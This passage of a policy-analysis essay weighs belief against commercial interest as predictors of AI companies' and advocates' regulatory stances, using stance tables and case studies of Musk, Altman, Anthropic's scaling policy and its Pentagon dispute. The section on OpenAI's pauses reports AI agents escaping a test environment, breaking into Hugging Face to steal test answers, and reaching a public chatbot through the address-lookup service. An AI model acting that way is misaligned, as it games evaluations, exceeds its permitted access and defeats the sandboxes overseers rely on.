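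An actor's own statements count for more than a journalist's account of them, and a leader's statements count as the organisation's. A statement has to address the measure or its central demand, because guessing stances from someone's general outlook would make outlook seem a better predictor than it is. "Mixed" covers support with serious reservations and stances that changed. "Silent" covers people who declined to take a side and cases with no clear statement on record. On open weights, "support" means wanting developers to stay free to publish them.

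| Issue | MIRI | FLI | Encode | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | a16z | Musk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | Mixed | Support | Silent | Silent | Oppose | Oppose | Oppose | Support |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Silent | Support | Support | Mixed | Oppose | Oppose | Oppose | Support |
| Chip export controls | Support | Support | Silent | Support | Mixed | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Open model weights | Oppose | Oppose | Silent | Mixed | Support | Support | Support | Support |
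| Preemption, 2025–2026 | Silent | Oppose | Oppose | Mixed | Support | Support | Support | Silent |
| SB 53 and RAISE | Silent | Support | Support | Support | Mixed | Mixed | Oppose | Silent |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Support | Support | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Silent | Silent | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Silent | Silent | Silent |

Yudkowsky refused to sign the pause letter because it asked for too little, though he called it an improvement. Altman said it lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and LeCun, then at Meta, rejected its premise.

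Anthropic first asked for changes to SB 1047. After the bill was amended, Dario Amodei told Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that he was not certain. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 the next year, it praised that bill for relying on disclosure and complained of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047.

On preemption, Amodei publicly opposed the 2025 attempt to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. But Anthropic's own draft federal bill, which leaked in October 2026, would override SB 53, RAISE and a newer Illinois law, according to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026).

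Nobody in the table supported or opposed the FRONTIER Act without qualification. Nathan Calvin of Encode called it "very much a step in the right direction" but said that important issues remained. Lori Trahan's office included him in *What They’re Saying*, a collection of favourable reactions that has none from AI companies or investors. OpenAI had called an earlier draft "a productive step forward" the week before the bill was introduced. Encode, a safety group, and OpenAI, which it has fought for years, therefore reacted in nearly the same words, so little can safely be inferred from either reaction.

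Andreessen's firm, a16z, has published its own federal programme, *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, without taking a stand on the bill. The roadmap would have developers disclose who built a model, when they released it, what it is for, which languages it supports and its terms of use. None of these facts would help anyone judge whether the model is dangerous. But the roadmap also suggests that a federal office might test models for "the ability to evade human control", although Andreessen in 2023 called the idea that AI would turn on people a category error. A government might run such tests only to show that the fear is groundless, but the firm was at least willing to have them run.

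Constraint among these actors is high. Five of them took clear sides on both the pause letter and SB 1047, and the first stance correctly predicted the second in every case. The same is true of the five who took clear sides on both SB 1047 and preemption. Of the five with clear stances on both SB 1047 and open weights, only Musk broke the pattern, by supporting both. In total, 14 of 15 predictions were correct. This is consistent with Converse's data, in which people who argue about policy for a living had much more consistent views than voters did.

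### When belief and profit disagree

To compare how well camp and financial interest predict stances, we have to decide in advance what each predicts. Based on what their leaders had said by 2023 about extinction, MIRI, FLI, Encode, Anthropic, OpenAI and Musk belong in the safety camp, and Meta and a16z belong with the accelerationists. We expect a safety advocate to support every measure in the table except preemption and the free release of weights. We expect an accelerationist to do the opposite, except on chips, because many accelerationists also want to beat China.

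MIRI, FLI and Encode sell no AI, so their finances give no basis for predicting their stances on these issues, and their 24 entries can't separate belief from financial interest. Neither can a16z's, since nearly everything it believes about AI policy would also make it money. Among the laboratories' entries, those on export controls must be excluded because a laboratory would want the controls whether it feared AI or Chinese competition. Those on the FRONTIER Act must be excluded too, because the act would impose audits but remove conflicting state laws, so a laboratory might gain or lose from it.

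That leaves 16 entries in which camp and interest predict different stances. In seven of them the actor took a clear side, and in three the stance was mixed:

| Actor and issue | Camp predicts | Interest predicts | Actual stance | Better predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, pause letter | Support | Oppose | Oppose | Interest |
| Meta, pause letter | Oppose | Support | Oppose | Camp |
| OpenAI, SB 1047 | Support | Oppose | Oppose | Interest |
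| Anthropic, SB 1047 | Support | Oppose | Mixed | Neither |
| Musk, SB 1047 | Support | Oppose | Support | Camp |
| Musk, open weights | Oppose | Support | Support | Interest |
| OpenAI, preemption | Oppose | Support | Support | Interest |
| Anthropic, preemption | Oppose | Support | Mixed | Neither |
| Anthropic, SB 53 and RAISE | Support | Oppose | Support | Camp |
| OpenAI, SB 53 and RAISE | Support | Oppose | Mixed | Neither |

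Meta would have benefited from the six-month pause because it applied only to systems stronger than GPT-4, and in March 2023 Meta had nothing nearly as good. Meta could have kept developing its models while OpenAI stood still. Musk has an interest in open weights because he started late, and latecomers lose less than the leaders when everyone can use last year's models for free.

Interest is the better predictor by four to three. That is close to chance, so the result is weak support for either predictor, and it depends on a few choices about how to count. Six of the 16 entries are silences. Three of these are from Anthropic, OpenAI and Musk, who did not respond publicly to the superintelligence statement, although Tegmark says he sent them invitations. If we count those three as refusals, interest leads by seven to three. Silence is easy and commits a company to nothing, so a company whose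 fears and profits conflict will often prefer it.

The result depends even more on which camp OpenAI is assigned to. Three of interest's four successes are OpenAI's, and without that company camp is the better predictor, by three successes to one. Someone might object that OpenAI was never really in the safety camp, despite what Altman signed. If we class it with the accelerationists, five of its entries stop being informative, because camp and interest then predict the same stances. A sixth becomes informative, because an accelerationist would support open weights and a company that sells access to closed models would not. OpenAI supports them, so camp leads by four to one. But this reclassification is close to circular, because the reason for it is the conduct that camp was supposed to predict.

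Stated beliefs about extinction seem to have been a poor guide to OpenAI's stances and a fairly good guide to everyone else's. Some of the correct predictions are weaker evidence than others. Anthropic had been publishing its own safety plan for two years when it endorsed SB 53, so it gave up very little by supporting a law that required one. Musk's support for SB 1047 is stronger evidence because he had more to lose from that bill.

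### Musk's reversals

Musk signed the pause letter in March 2023. He had incorporated a new AI company, xAI, in Nevada about two weeks before the letter appeared, though this did not become public until April. When he launched the company that July, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause was unrealistic, so he would try to build it well. By November xAI had a chatbot, Grok, and by the following summer it had raised $6 billion and was installing 100,000 chips in Memphis.

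His critics said that he wanted his competitors to stop while he caught up, and the dates support them. A six-month pause on systems stronger than GPT-4 would have required no sacrifice from a company with no system, so signing the letter was a poor test of his sincerity.

In August 2024, with the California legislature about to vote, Musk wrote on X that the state should probably pass SB 1047. He called it "a tough call" that would upset some people, and said he had favoured regulating AI for more than 20 years. His company xAI was about to train models expensive enough for the bill to cover, and had fewer staff than Google or OpenAI to handle the paperwork. He also disagreed with Andreessen on the bill, a month after both had endorsed Trump.

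Musk was suing OpenAI at the time and may have enjoyed backing a bill that it opposed. But the bill would have bound his own company equally, so a wish to annoy Altman doesn't easily explain his support. That constraint also makes his endorsement, though it was only a post, better evidence of his beliefs than his signature on the letter.

Musk's business changed between 2023 and 2024, but he said throughout that AI might be catastrophic and that governments should regulate it. Converse's idea of constraint over time implies that if Musk had changed his mind about the danger when he founded xAI, he should also have turned against regulation, but he still supported it. Fear of AI had already led him to help found another laboratory, OpenAI, in 2015.

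Musk has since been much quieter. In early 2025, when he had more influence in the White House than any other businessman, he took no clear public position on whether the federal government should override state AI laws. In July 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter of the European Union's voluntary code for AI developers and called other parts of the code harmful to innovation.

### Altman's path from licences and back

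In May 2023 Altman asked the Senate for an agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke those licences. Within a week or so, he said in London that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the EU's proposed AI law, then withdrew the remark.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, arguing in a letter that frontier safety was a matter for the federal government. This was at least compatible with what Altman had told the Senate. But when the company set out what it wanted from the federal government in March 2025, it no longer asked for licences. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that OpenAI proposed letting companies volunteer their models for federal review in return for protection from state rules on the security of frontier models. Two months later, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before the release of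 a model would be "disastrous".

OpenAI next tried to soften the state laws. In an August 2025 letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked Newsom to let companies satisfy California's requirements by following federal or international ones. After Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI was "pleased" with the law as a path towards harmony with federal rules, according to Matsui (2025), a California congresswoman's letter opposing preemption.

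OpenAI backed SB 3444 in Illinois, which would protect developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured 100 or more people, or did at least $1 billion in damage. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* reports that a company would qualify only if it had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. The extinction statement gave no reason to expect its signatories to support such a bill.

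During 2026 OpenAI moved back towards supporting regulation. By late May it had endorsed another Illinois bill, SB 315, which requires the outside audits that Bores had to drop in New York. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that OpenAI published a plan for federal rules on 2 June, the same week Altman met congressional leaders. In mid-July, Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, still warned the states against "mission creep" and wanted federal experts to do the technical reviews.

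By 9 September, Lehane had gone much further. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), he called for mandatory national safety requirements and shared standards on when development should slow or stop. He endorsed four more California bills and conceded that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them. He also listed SB 53 and RAISE among the laws OpenAI had supported, though this overstates the support in the letter to Newsom.

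The same article listed independent audits in a Massachusetts bill among the things OpenAI supported. Six days earlier, The Information had reported that OpenAI and Google opposed the bill's AI provisions while Anthropic and safety groups backed them, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Both reports can be true if OpenAI supported the audits but opposed the rest of the provisions, or if it changed its position between the two reports.

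Lehane attributes the change to a recent jump in what AI can do. That is a reasonable explanation for Altman's move toward regulation, but not for his earlier move away from it between 2023 and 2025, when AI also became far more capable. A single belief about danger can't explain why he moved in both directions as the danger grew.

Commercial interest predicts these stances better. In 2023 OpenAI was well ahead, so a licensing requirement would have slowed the companies behind it. By 2025 several rivals had caught up, and the same requirement would have slowed OpenAI too. By the summer of 2026 three large states had passed laws, others were preparing stricter ones, and a single federal standard had become the least burdensome outcome still available. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic would hardly have endorsed SB 315 if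 they had expected compliance to be onerous.

But politics explains the path about as well as profit does. Altman asked for licences when senators of both parties were receptive, dropped the request under an administration that disliked regulation, and returned to the idea when voters had turned against the industry. A sincere man who thinks he can protect the world only if his company stays in favour might do the same. Still, his fears did not predict his policies. Someone who knew in May 2023 that Altman feared extinction would have guessed wrong about nearly every stance his company took over the next two and a half years.

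### Principles under pressure

Both camps describe their positions on preemption as matters of principle. A simple test is whether people who want Washington to set the rules for AI would accept strict federal rules, and whether people who believe in states' rights would defend a state that wants no rules.

Safety advocates don't claim much attachment to the states. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who shares their fears, saw the White House's 2026 framework as largely an attempt to kill SB 53 and RAISE while offering nothing in return, but he wrote in *The Federal AI Policy Framework* that he could find it acceptable if it made an exception for laws on frontier risks. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI safeguards, would accept narrow preemption if the federal law included mandatory standards and a way to stop a dangerous model. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier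 AI Governance* would leave the states full authority until then. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which backed SB 53 and RAISE, told Transformer that strong state laws give his side "a stronger hand to play". All three have followed the principle that frontier AI needs strict rules, whether state or federal.

The accelerationists' stated principle is clearer. a16z's *The Little Tech Agenda for AI* calls for governments to regulate the use of AI but not its development, and the firm's roadmap assigns development to Congress and harmful uses to the states. The firm applied this principle consistently in opposing SB 1047, SB 53 and RAISE.

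The firm's allies have been less predictable. In May 2026 the American Innovators Network, a group the firm backs, opposed SB 315 in Illinois. Build American AI, which belongs to the super PAC network that the firm's founders fund, expressed support for the same bill after it passed. An OpenAI researcher took this as a possible sign of improvement, but the group could equally have expressed support only because the bill had already passed.

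A much harder test came in June 2026, when the federal government began deciding which models people could use. It effectively restricted Anthropic's most capable models, in one case through export controls, and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. ARI called the result "a de facto frontier AI licensing scheme". Accelerationists had warned against licences for three years, and this scheme had no statute behind it, but its first target was Anthropic, the company whose warnings they most resented.

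Some opponents of regulation objected when the government pressured Anthropic. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, condemned the Pentagon's attempt to punish the company earlier in the year. Andreessen and his firm do not appear to have made a similar protest, then or in June. They may have complained in private, or thought that national security was an exception. But the firm's founders have put tens of millions of dollars into election campaigns against strict AI laws, so one might have expected the firm to say something publicly when the government kept a finished model off the market.

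Safety advocates could have failed the same test in the opposite way, by cheering the decision, since they had wanted a government able to stop dangerous models and now had one. The Institute for Law & AI, whose researchers have praised the FRONTIER Act, took no view on whether the decision was wise, but objected that the government had improvised with powers of doubtful legality and denied the company due process. ARI asked for a fair and clearly defined procedure. These objections would be more convincing if both organisations had made them on behalf of Meta, because it was easy to defend a company that many of their allies admire.

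### How far the table can be trusted

The count of 16 entries exaggerates how much evidence there is. SB 1047, SB 53, RAISE and preemption all concern whether a state may regulate the largest developers, so an actor who had decided that question would take consistent positions on all four. For the same reason, the 14 correct guesses out of 15 overstate how predictable stances were.

The table shows no clear stance in 23 of its 64 entries, more than a third. Encode has no clear stance on half the issues and Musk has none on five, which may only mean that nobody asked them. MIRI wants an international halt and has had little involvement in fights over state bills. One overlooked letter could change several of these entries, and a change to an informative one could reverse a score of four to three.

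Choosing different actors would also have changed the result. Google and Microsoft have said less than OpenAI about extinction and have followed their interests at least as closely, so adding them would have given both predictors more successes without helping to distinguish between them. The most useful additions would be people whose beliefs and finances conflict, such as an investor with large AI holdings who wants a ban on superintelligence. Jaan Tallinn is one of the few such people. The institute he co-founded has sided with the safety camp on every issue it has addressed, though his fortune depends partly on Anthropic.

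The choice of issues is a stricter limit on what the table can show. Every row concerns a measure that safety advocates think would affect the likelihood of a catastrophe. If the camps wanted the same future and disagreed only about how dangerous it would be to get there, they would still have taken opposite sides on SB 1047, preemption and the superintelligence statement. The table can therefore help to separate belief from profit as motives, but it can't test whether Torres was right about the worldview behind the belief.

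## Limits that companies and investors accepted on themselves

A self-imposed limit should be better evidence of what a company's leaders believe than support for a bill that would also restrict its rivals. When a company restricts only itself, its rivals can take whatever business it turns down.

Anthropic finished training the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the summer of 2022 but did not release it until March 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and had an estimated 100 million users within about two months. In its case study of how AI companies signal their intentions, CSET treated Anthropic's delay as a costly signal, because the company had passed up an early lead to avoid setting off a rush of careless releases.

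Anthropic's founders and investors bore the cost of delaying Claude's release, but nobody knows how large it was. Anthropic was unknown and had few chips, so it might not have won 100 million users even without the delay. It could also end the delay at any time, and it gained a reputation for caution that later helped it attract customers and recruits. Some people in the safety camp suspect that OpenAI heard about Claude and released ChatGPT sooner as a result. If so, the delay did little good, though it would still be evidence of what Anthropic's leaders intended.

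Anthropic did not make this restraint a rule. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus and advertised it as better than its competitors on most common benchmarks. Critics say the company's leaders had given early investors and staff reason to expect that it would never advance the frontier of AI capabilities.

### The board that dismissed Altman

Helen Toner, who co-wrote CSET's study, was also a director of OpenAI. *The New York Times* reported that in October 2023 Altman reproached her for the study because it compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic while federal regulators were investigating OpenAI. A few weeks later, she and three other directors dismissed him.

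OpenAI's investors accepted unusual limits on their control and their profits. A nonprofit controlled the business, and the nonprofit's directors owed their duty to humanity, not to shareholders. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and OpenAI advised them to think of the money as something like a donation. Microsoft committed about $13 billion on these terms and got no vote on who ran the company.

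The directors said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to follow him to Microsoft. Many of them had money at stake, since a planned share sale valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. When executives warned that dismissing Altman could destroy the company, Toner replied that its destruction might be consistent with its mission, according to the *Times*. Altman returned within five days, and Toner lost her board seat.

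There is little evidence that the episode was a battle between safety and speed, as many commentators described it. Emmett Shear, the interim chief executive, said the directors had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety. A law firm that reviewed the events for the next board blamed a breakdown of trust. Toner later said that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about several matters, including the company's safety processes. Ilya Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and then signed the employees' letter demanding his return, so even a signature on that letter doesn't reliably show what the signer believed.

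The independent directors owned no shares, so they were risking other people's money. Their vote is fair evidence that they took their duty seriously, but they stood to lose much less from it than the staff did. The investors' acceptance of the limit is even weaker evidence, because the limit held only while nobody had a strong reason to fight it. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised and removed the cap on returns. The nonprofit kept about 26% of the shares and the power to appoint directors.

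### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied each level of dangerous capability to a set of safeguards. If the company could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to the clause quoted by PC Gamer. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the promise as covering the release of models as well as their development.

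In May 2025 Anthropic kept the part of the promise that had come due by activating its third level of safeguards, mainly filters to stop people from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic said this was feasible at a reasonable cost. It had left the higher levels largely undefined, hoping to define them later.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the promise instead. Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds were much vaguer than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not good enough to show that the risk was high. More powerful models were available before longer laboratory trials ended. The company had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments to act, but the US government had become more interested in competitiveness.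 It added that a single company might be unable to meet the higher standards, citing the research organisation RAND, which thinks that protecting a model from the most capable foreign spies is not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels to make compliance easy, but that this would have defeated the policy's purpose. The new version separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It sets public goals that Anthropic calls nonbinding and will grade itself on. It also requires a report on the risks of Anthropic's models every three to six months, which outsiders must review in some circumstances. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company also blamed "heightened competition".

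Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. Some of them concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything.

This is very close to the earlier example of a company that drops a promise once keeping it would hurt the business. In 2023 Anthropic had little revenue to lose. By February 2026 its revenue was running at about $14 billion a year, and a long pause might have ruined it. A cynical company would have dropped the promise at about this point, but so would a sincere one that had come to think a pause would only hand the lead to someone less careful, which is the reasoning of Tegmark's Camp A. The revision therefore does little to settle whether Anthropic's leaders are sincere. It does show that the promise never bound them, since the company could rewrite the policy before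 the demanding part applied. The company mainly lost the trust of people who had relied on the policy.

Anthropic did hold back a model six weeks later. DGI's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that the company published a 244-page report on Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model, but declined to release the model publicly because it was too good at breaking into computer systems. Selected partners got access so they could fix their software first. In June, Anthropic began selling the public a model of the same class with more safeguards. The delay cost the company about two months of public sales, but the announcement was also very good publicity for the model.

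### The two uses Anthropic refused the Pentagon

On the day Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, met the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, about a different limit. The Pentagon had awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion, says the company had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth wanted it to allow every lawful use and gave Amodei three days to agree, but Amodei refused on the second day.

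President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, a label normally reserved for businesses linked to adversaries such as China. The Pentagon's technology chief then gave the department at most 180 days to remove Claude. According to MeriTalk, the first court rulings meant that defence contractors could not use Claude for Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere.

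Anthropic sued under two laws, and the courts disagreed. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views. Like the economists, she inferred officials' beliefs from their actions. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes her as noting that the Pentagon kept seeking work with Anthropic after calling it dangerous, which she thought inconsistent with "a genuine fear". In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one. The majority accepted Hegseth's argument that a heavily restricted model might shut down during a military operation.

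Losing the contract meant losing at most about 1.4% of a year's revenue, but the label could lead to a much larger loss. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the company says it lost billions of dollars in business and its reputation was damaged shortly before it listed its shares. A company suing the government has a reason to give a high figure, but Hegseth had threatened the label before the deadline, so Amodei knew he was risking much more than the contract.

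Anthropic also gained from the dispute. Claude overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's American chart of free apps that weekend. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* reports that nearly a thousand people at the two companies asked their employers to resist the demands Anthropic had refused, which may have helped Anthropic recruit. Anthropic's stock-market listing still went ahead in November, so the refusal evidently didn't cripple the company.

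Whether the refusal separates sincere companies from insincere ones depends on what Amodei could have foreseen in February. He could not be sure that it would be popular with app users, but he knew it would anger a government that had already threatened him. His competitors faced the same choice and chose differently. OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's punishment (Fortune, 2026), though Altman said that it preserved similar limits. Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* describes both OpenAI and xAI as having given in. An executive who cared only about money would probably have done the same. The refusal is therefore the best evidence in the record that a leading AI company's executives will accept financial losses for a principle.

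But neither of Anthropic's objections was based on fear of superintelligence. It said that AI was not yet reliable enough to control weapons, a problem that better AI could solve. It opposed domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, and a more reliable model would only make that violation worse.

### A letter asking for brakes

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Amodei. The statement had 1,224 by the next day.

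The statement didn't ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause" but want to have the option later (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count of signatories by employer, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn:

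| Company | Signatories | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The order could mean that fear of AI is most common at Anthropic, or that people sign more readily when their chief executive has signed. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording. Employees rarely risk their careers by publicly agreeing with their chief executive, but some evidently still worried. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the first day's list, contains 267 anonymous signatures, nearly a quarter of the total. Hardly anyone from Musk's AI company seems to have signed.

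People with very different hopes for AI agreed to the same request. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. A colleague who posts as viemccoy assured his accelerationist followers that he would fight any permanent pause, and looked forward to a galaxy shared with "a pantheon of artificial superintelligences". Nate Soares, who runs Yudkowsky's institute, thought the wording was vague enough for both to accept. He complained that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge's chance of collapse was small or large, the authorities would close it, and its engineers would not begin their statement by praising better commutes.

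### OpenAI's two pauses

A week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed testing environment and broken into another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls Altman a leading proponent of acceleration, but he said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

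OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the new security work caused "great cost and delays". The company also put its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. Its new monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026) reports that customers will not have to pay for it.

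The improvements did not stop an agent that was supposed to have no internet access from sending questions to a public chatbot on 20 September. It did so through the service that translates web addresses into the numbers computers use. OpenAI published an account of the escape within a week and stopped training again (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days.

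These pauses cost OpenAI money, and nobody forced it to take them. But almost any company would pause after its product had broken into someone else's computers, just as an airline grounds its planes after a crash whether its managers care about passengers or only about lawsuits. To use invented numbers, suppose a company that fears losing control of AI would pause after such an incident with a probability of 0.95, and a company that fears only courts and customers would do so with a probability of 0.8. An observer who had thought the two kinds of company equally likely should now put the chance that the company fears losing control at 54%. If the company had paused before anything went wrong, when the probabilities might be 0.3 and 0.02, the observer should put that chance at 94%.

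A pause after an incident is even weaker evidence of ideology. An accelerationist who wants machines to succeed humans still doesn't want current models stealing passwords, and an escape that frightens voters may lead to the laws he most dislikes. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reported that Altman gave a similar reason in September, saying the shift to safety would be worth it to keep people confident in American AI companies.

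The commercial loss was also smaller than the word "pause" suggests. By 1 September OpenAI was explaining the safeguards under which it would release Astra, the first model it had rated "Critical" for its hacking ability. Ten days later customers were using Astra so heavily that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). A company short of chips loses less by pausing its training if it can use the idle chips to serve customers.

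The hold on the largest run is more informative because OpenAI had not caught that model doing anything wrong. Anthropic, by contrast, called in June for a globally coordinated way to pause but said in August that it did not itself need to slow down.

At the end of November, Altman and Greg Brockman made a more ambitious proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would loosen as people became more confident in the safeguards and more capable themselves. Brockman had put millions of dollars into Leading the Future, so this is one of the few cases in which a major donor to the campaign against strict AI laws has asked for a limit on his own company's main product. The proposal does not yet require OpenAI to give anything up. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build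 more capable AI* (2026) points out that it specifies neither the first threshold nor the evidence a company would need to pass it.

### Anthropic's laws and Anthropic's bill

A law binds a company more firmly than a policy it sets itself, because the company can't repeal the law when competition increases. Anthropic gave up little when it endorsed SB 53 and SB 315, but those laws would make it harder for the company to stop publishing its safety plans.

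The federal bill that Anthropic was privately circulating in Congress is counterevidence. Politico published the draft on 16 October 2026. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, and would not require outside evaluators checking the companies to have a licence. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

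"Imminent" is a much harder standard to meet than the "serious" risk of catastrophe that Anthropic had named in July. A model that might help someone build a weapon in a year could pose a serious risk without posing an imminent one, and Anthropic could keep selling it during the legal dispute.

The leak is moderately strong evidence that Anthropic supports stricter regulation in public than in private. A company that wants strict limits on itself would usually open the negotiation with a strict draft and let others weaken it. However, Anthropic may have written what it thought a Republican Congress could pass, since a weak law might be better than another year without one. After the criticism, it said that the wording that would override state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

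### The Accord, and whether companies keep their word

On 29 September 2026 the leading AI companies signed a set of voluntary commitments with President Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

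This is a clear case of pooling. The heads of Anthropic and Nvidia disagree completely about how dangerous AI is, yet both companies signed. An audit costs companies that large very little, while refusing could have been very expensive, because the same administration had kept finished Anthropic and OpenAI models off the market that summer. An observer can therefore learn almost nothing about a company from its signature. The companies may begin to differ in 2027, if some choose strict auditors and publish the findings while others do neither.

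Outside reviews of earlier promises give some idea of what to expect. In November 2026 METR reviewed the risk report that Anthropic had issued in August under its revised policy, and concluded that the company had understated how much AI was speeding up its research. Anthropic had at least accepted a reviewer willing to criticize it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* of December 2025 gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Meta and xAI a D. That ranking partly matches what the companies' leaders have said about extinction, except in Musk's case, but the institute is itself a leading member of the safety camp.

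Also in December 2025, Stelling and colleagues compared 12 companies' safety policies with the standards of industries such as aviation and nuclear power in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Earlier that year, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on whether they had kept their promises to the Biden administration. The average score was just over half. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting their model weights from theft. The researchers could count only what companies had disclosed, so a company that protected its weights well without disclosing it would also have scored zero.

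High scores may not reflect conviction. OpenAI ranked first, yet over the same two years it had opposed SB 1047 and asked the federal government to shield it from state laws. Large companies can also afford staff to write the documents that such studies count.

### What accelerationists gave up

Andreessen Horowitz has not announced any rule against funding profitable AI companies whose products are dangerous. In November 2023 more than 35 other venture capital firms promised to encourage responsible practices, such as testing, in the start-ups they backed, though they promised only reasonable efforts. Andreessen Horowitz did not join them. In 2012 Andreessen, Horowitz and their fellow partners pledged to give at least half of their income from venture capital to charity, which limits their own wealth but does not restrict AI. The pledge is slight evidence that Andreessen's political donations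 are sincere, because someone who gives away half of his profits has less to gain from a friendlier AI law.

Companies close to the accelerationists have accepted some restrictions on paper. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that they would set themselves. The signatories included Meta and Mistral, a French developer that had raised an investment round led by Andreessen's firm. Meta published its thresholds in February 2025 and said it would stop work on any system that posed a "critical" risk it could not reduce. Mistral missed the deadline for publishing its own. Meta's promise closely resembles the one that Anthropic abandoned a year later. Meta has never said that a model reached the threshold, so the promise has required no sacrifice from Meta so far.

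Accelerationists' most substantial sacrifice follows from their own principle that no small group of companies should control AI. Meta spent enormous sums training its Llama models and then let almost anyone download the weights. It gave up the fees it could have charged and, more importantly, its control over what people did with the models. Meta cannot recall a published model, whereas Anthropic could rewrite its policy and OpenAI's investors could remove the cap on their profits.

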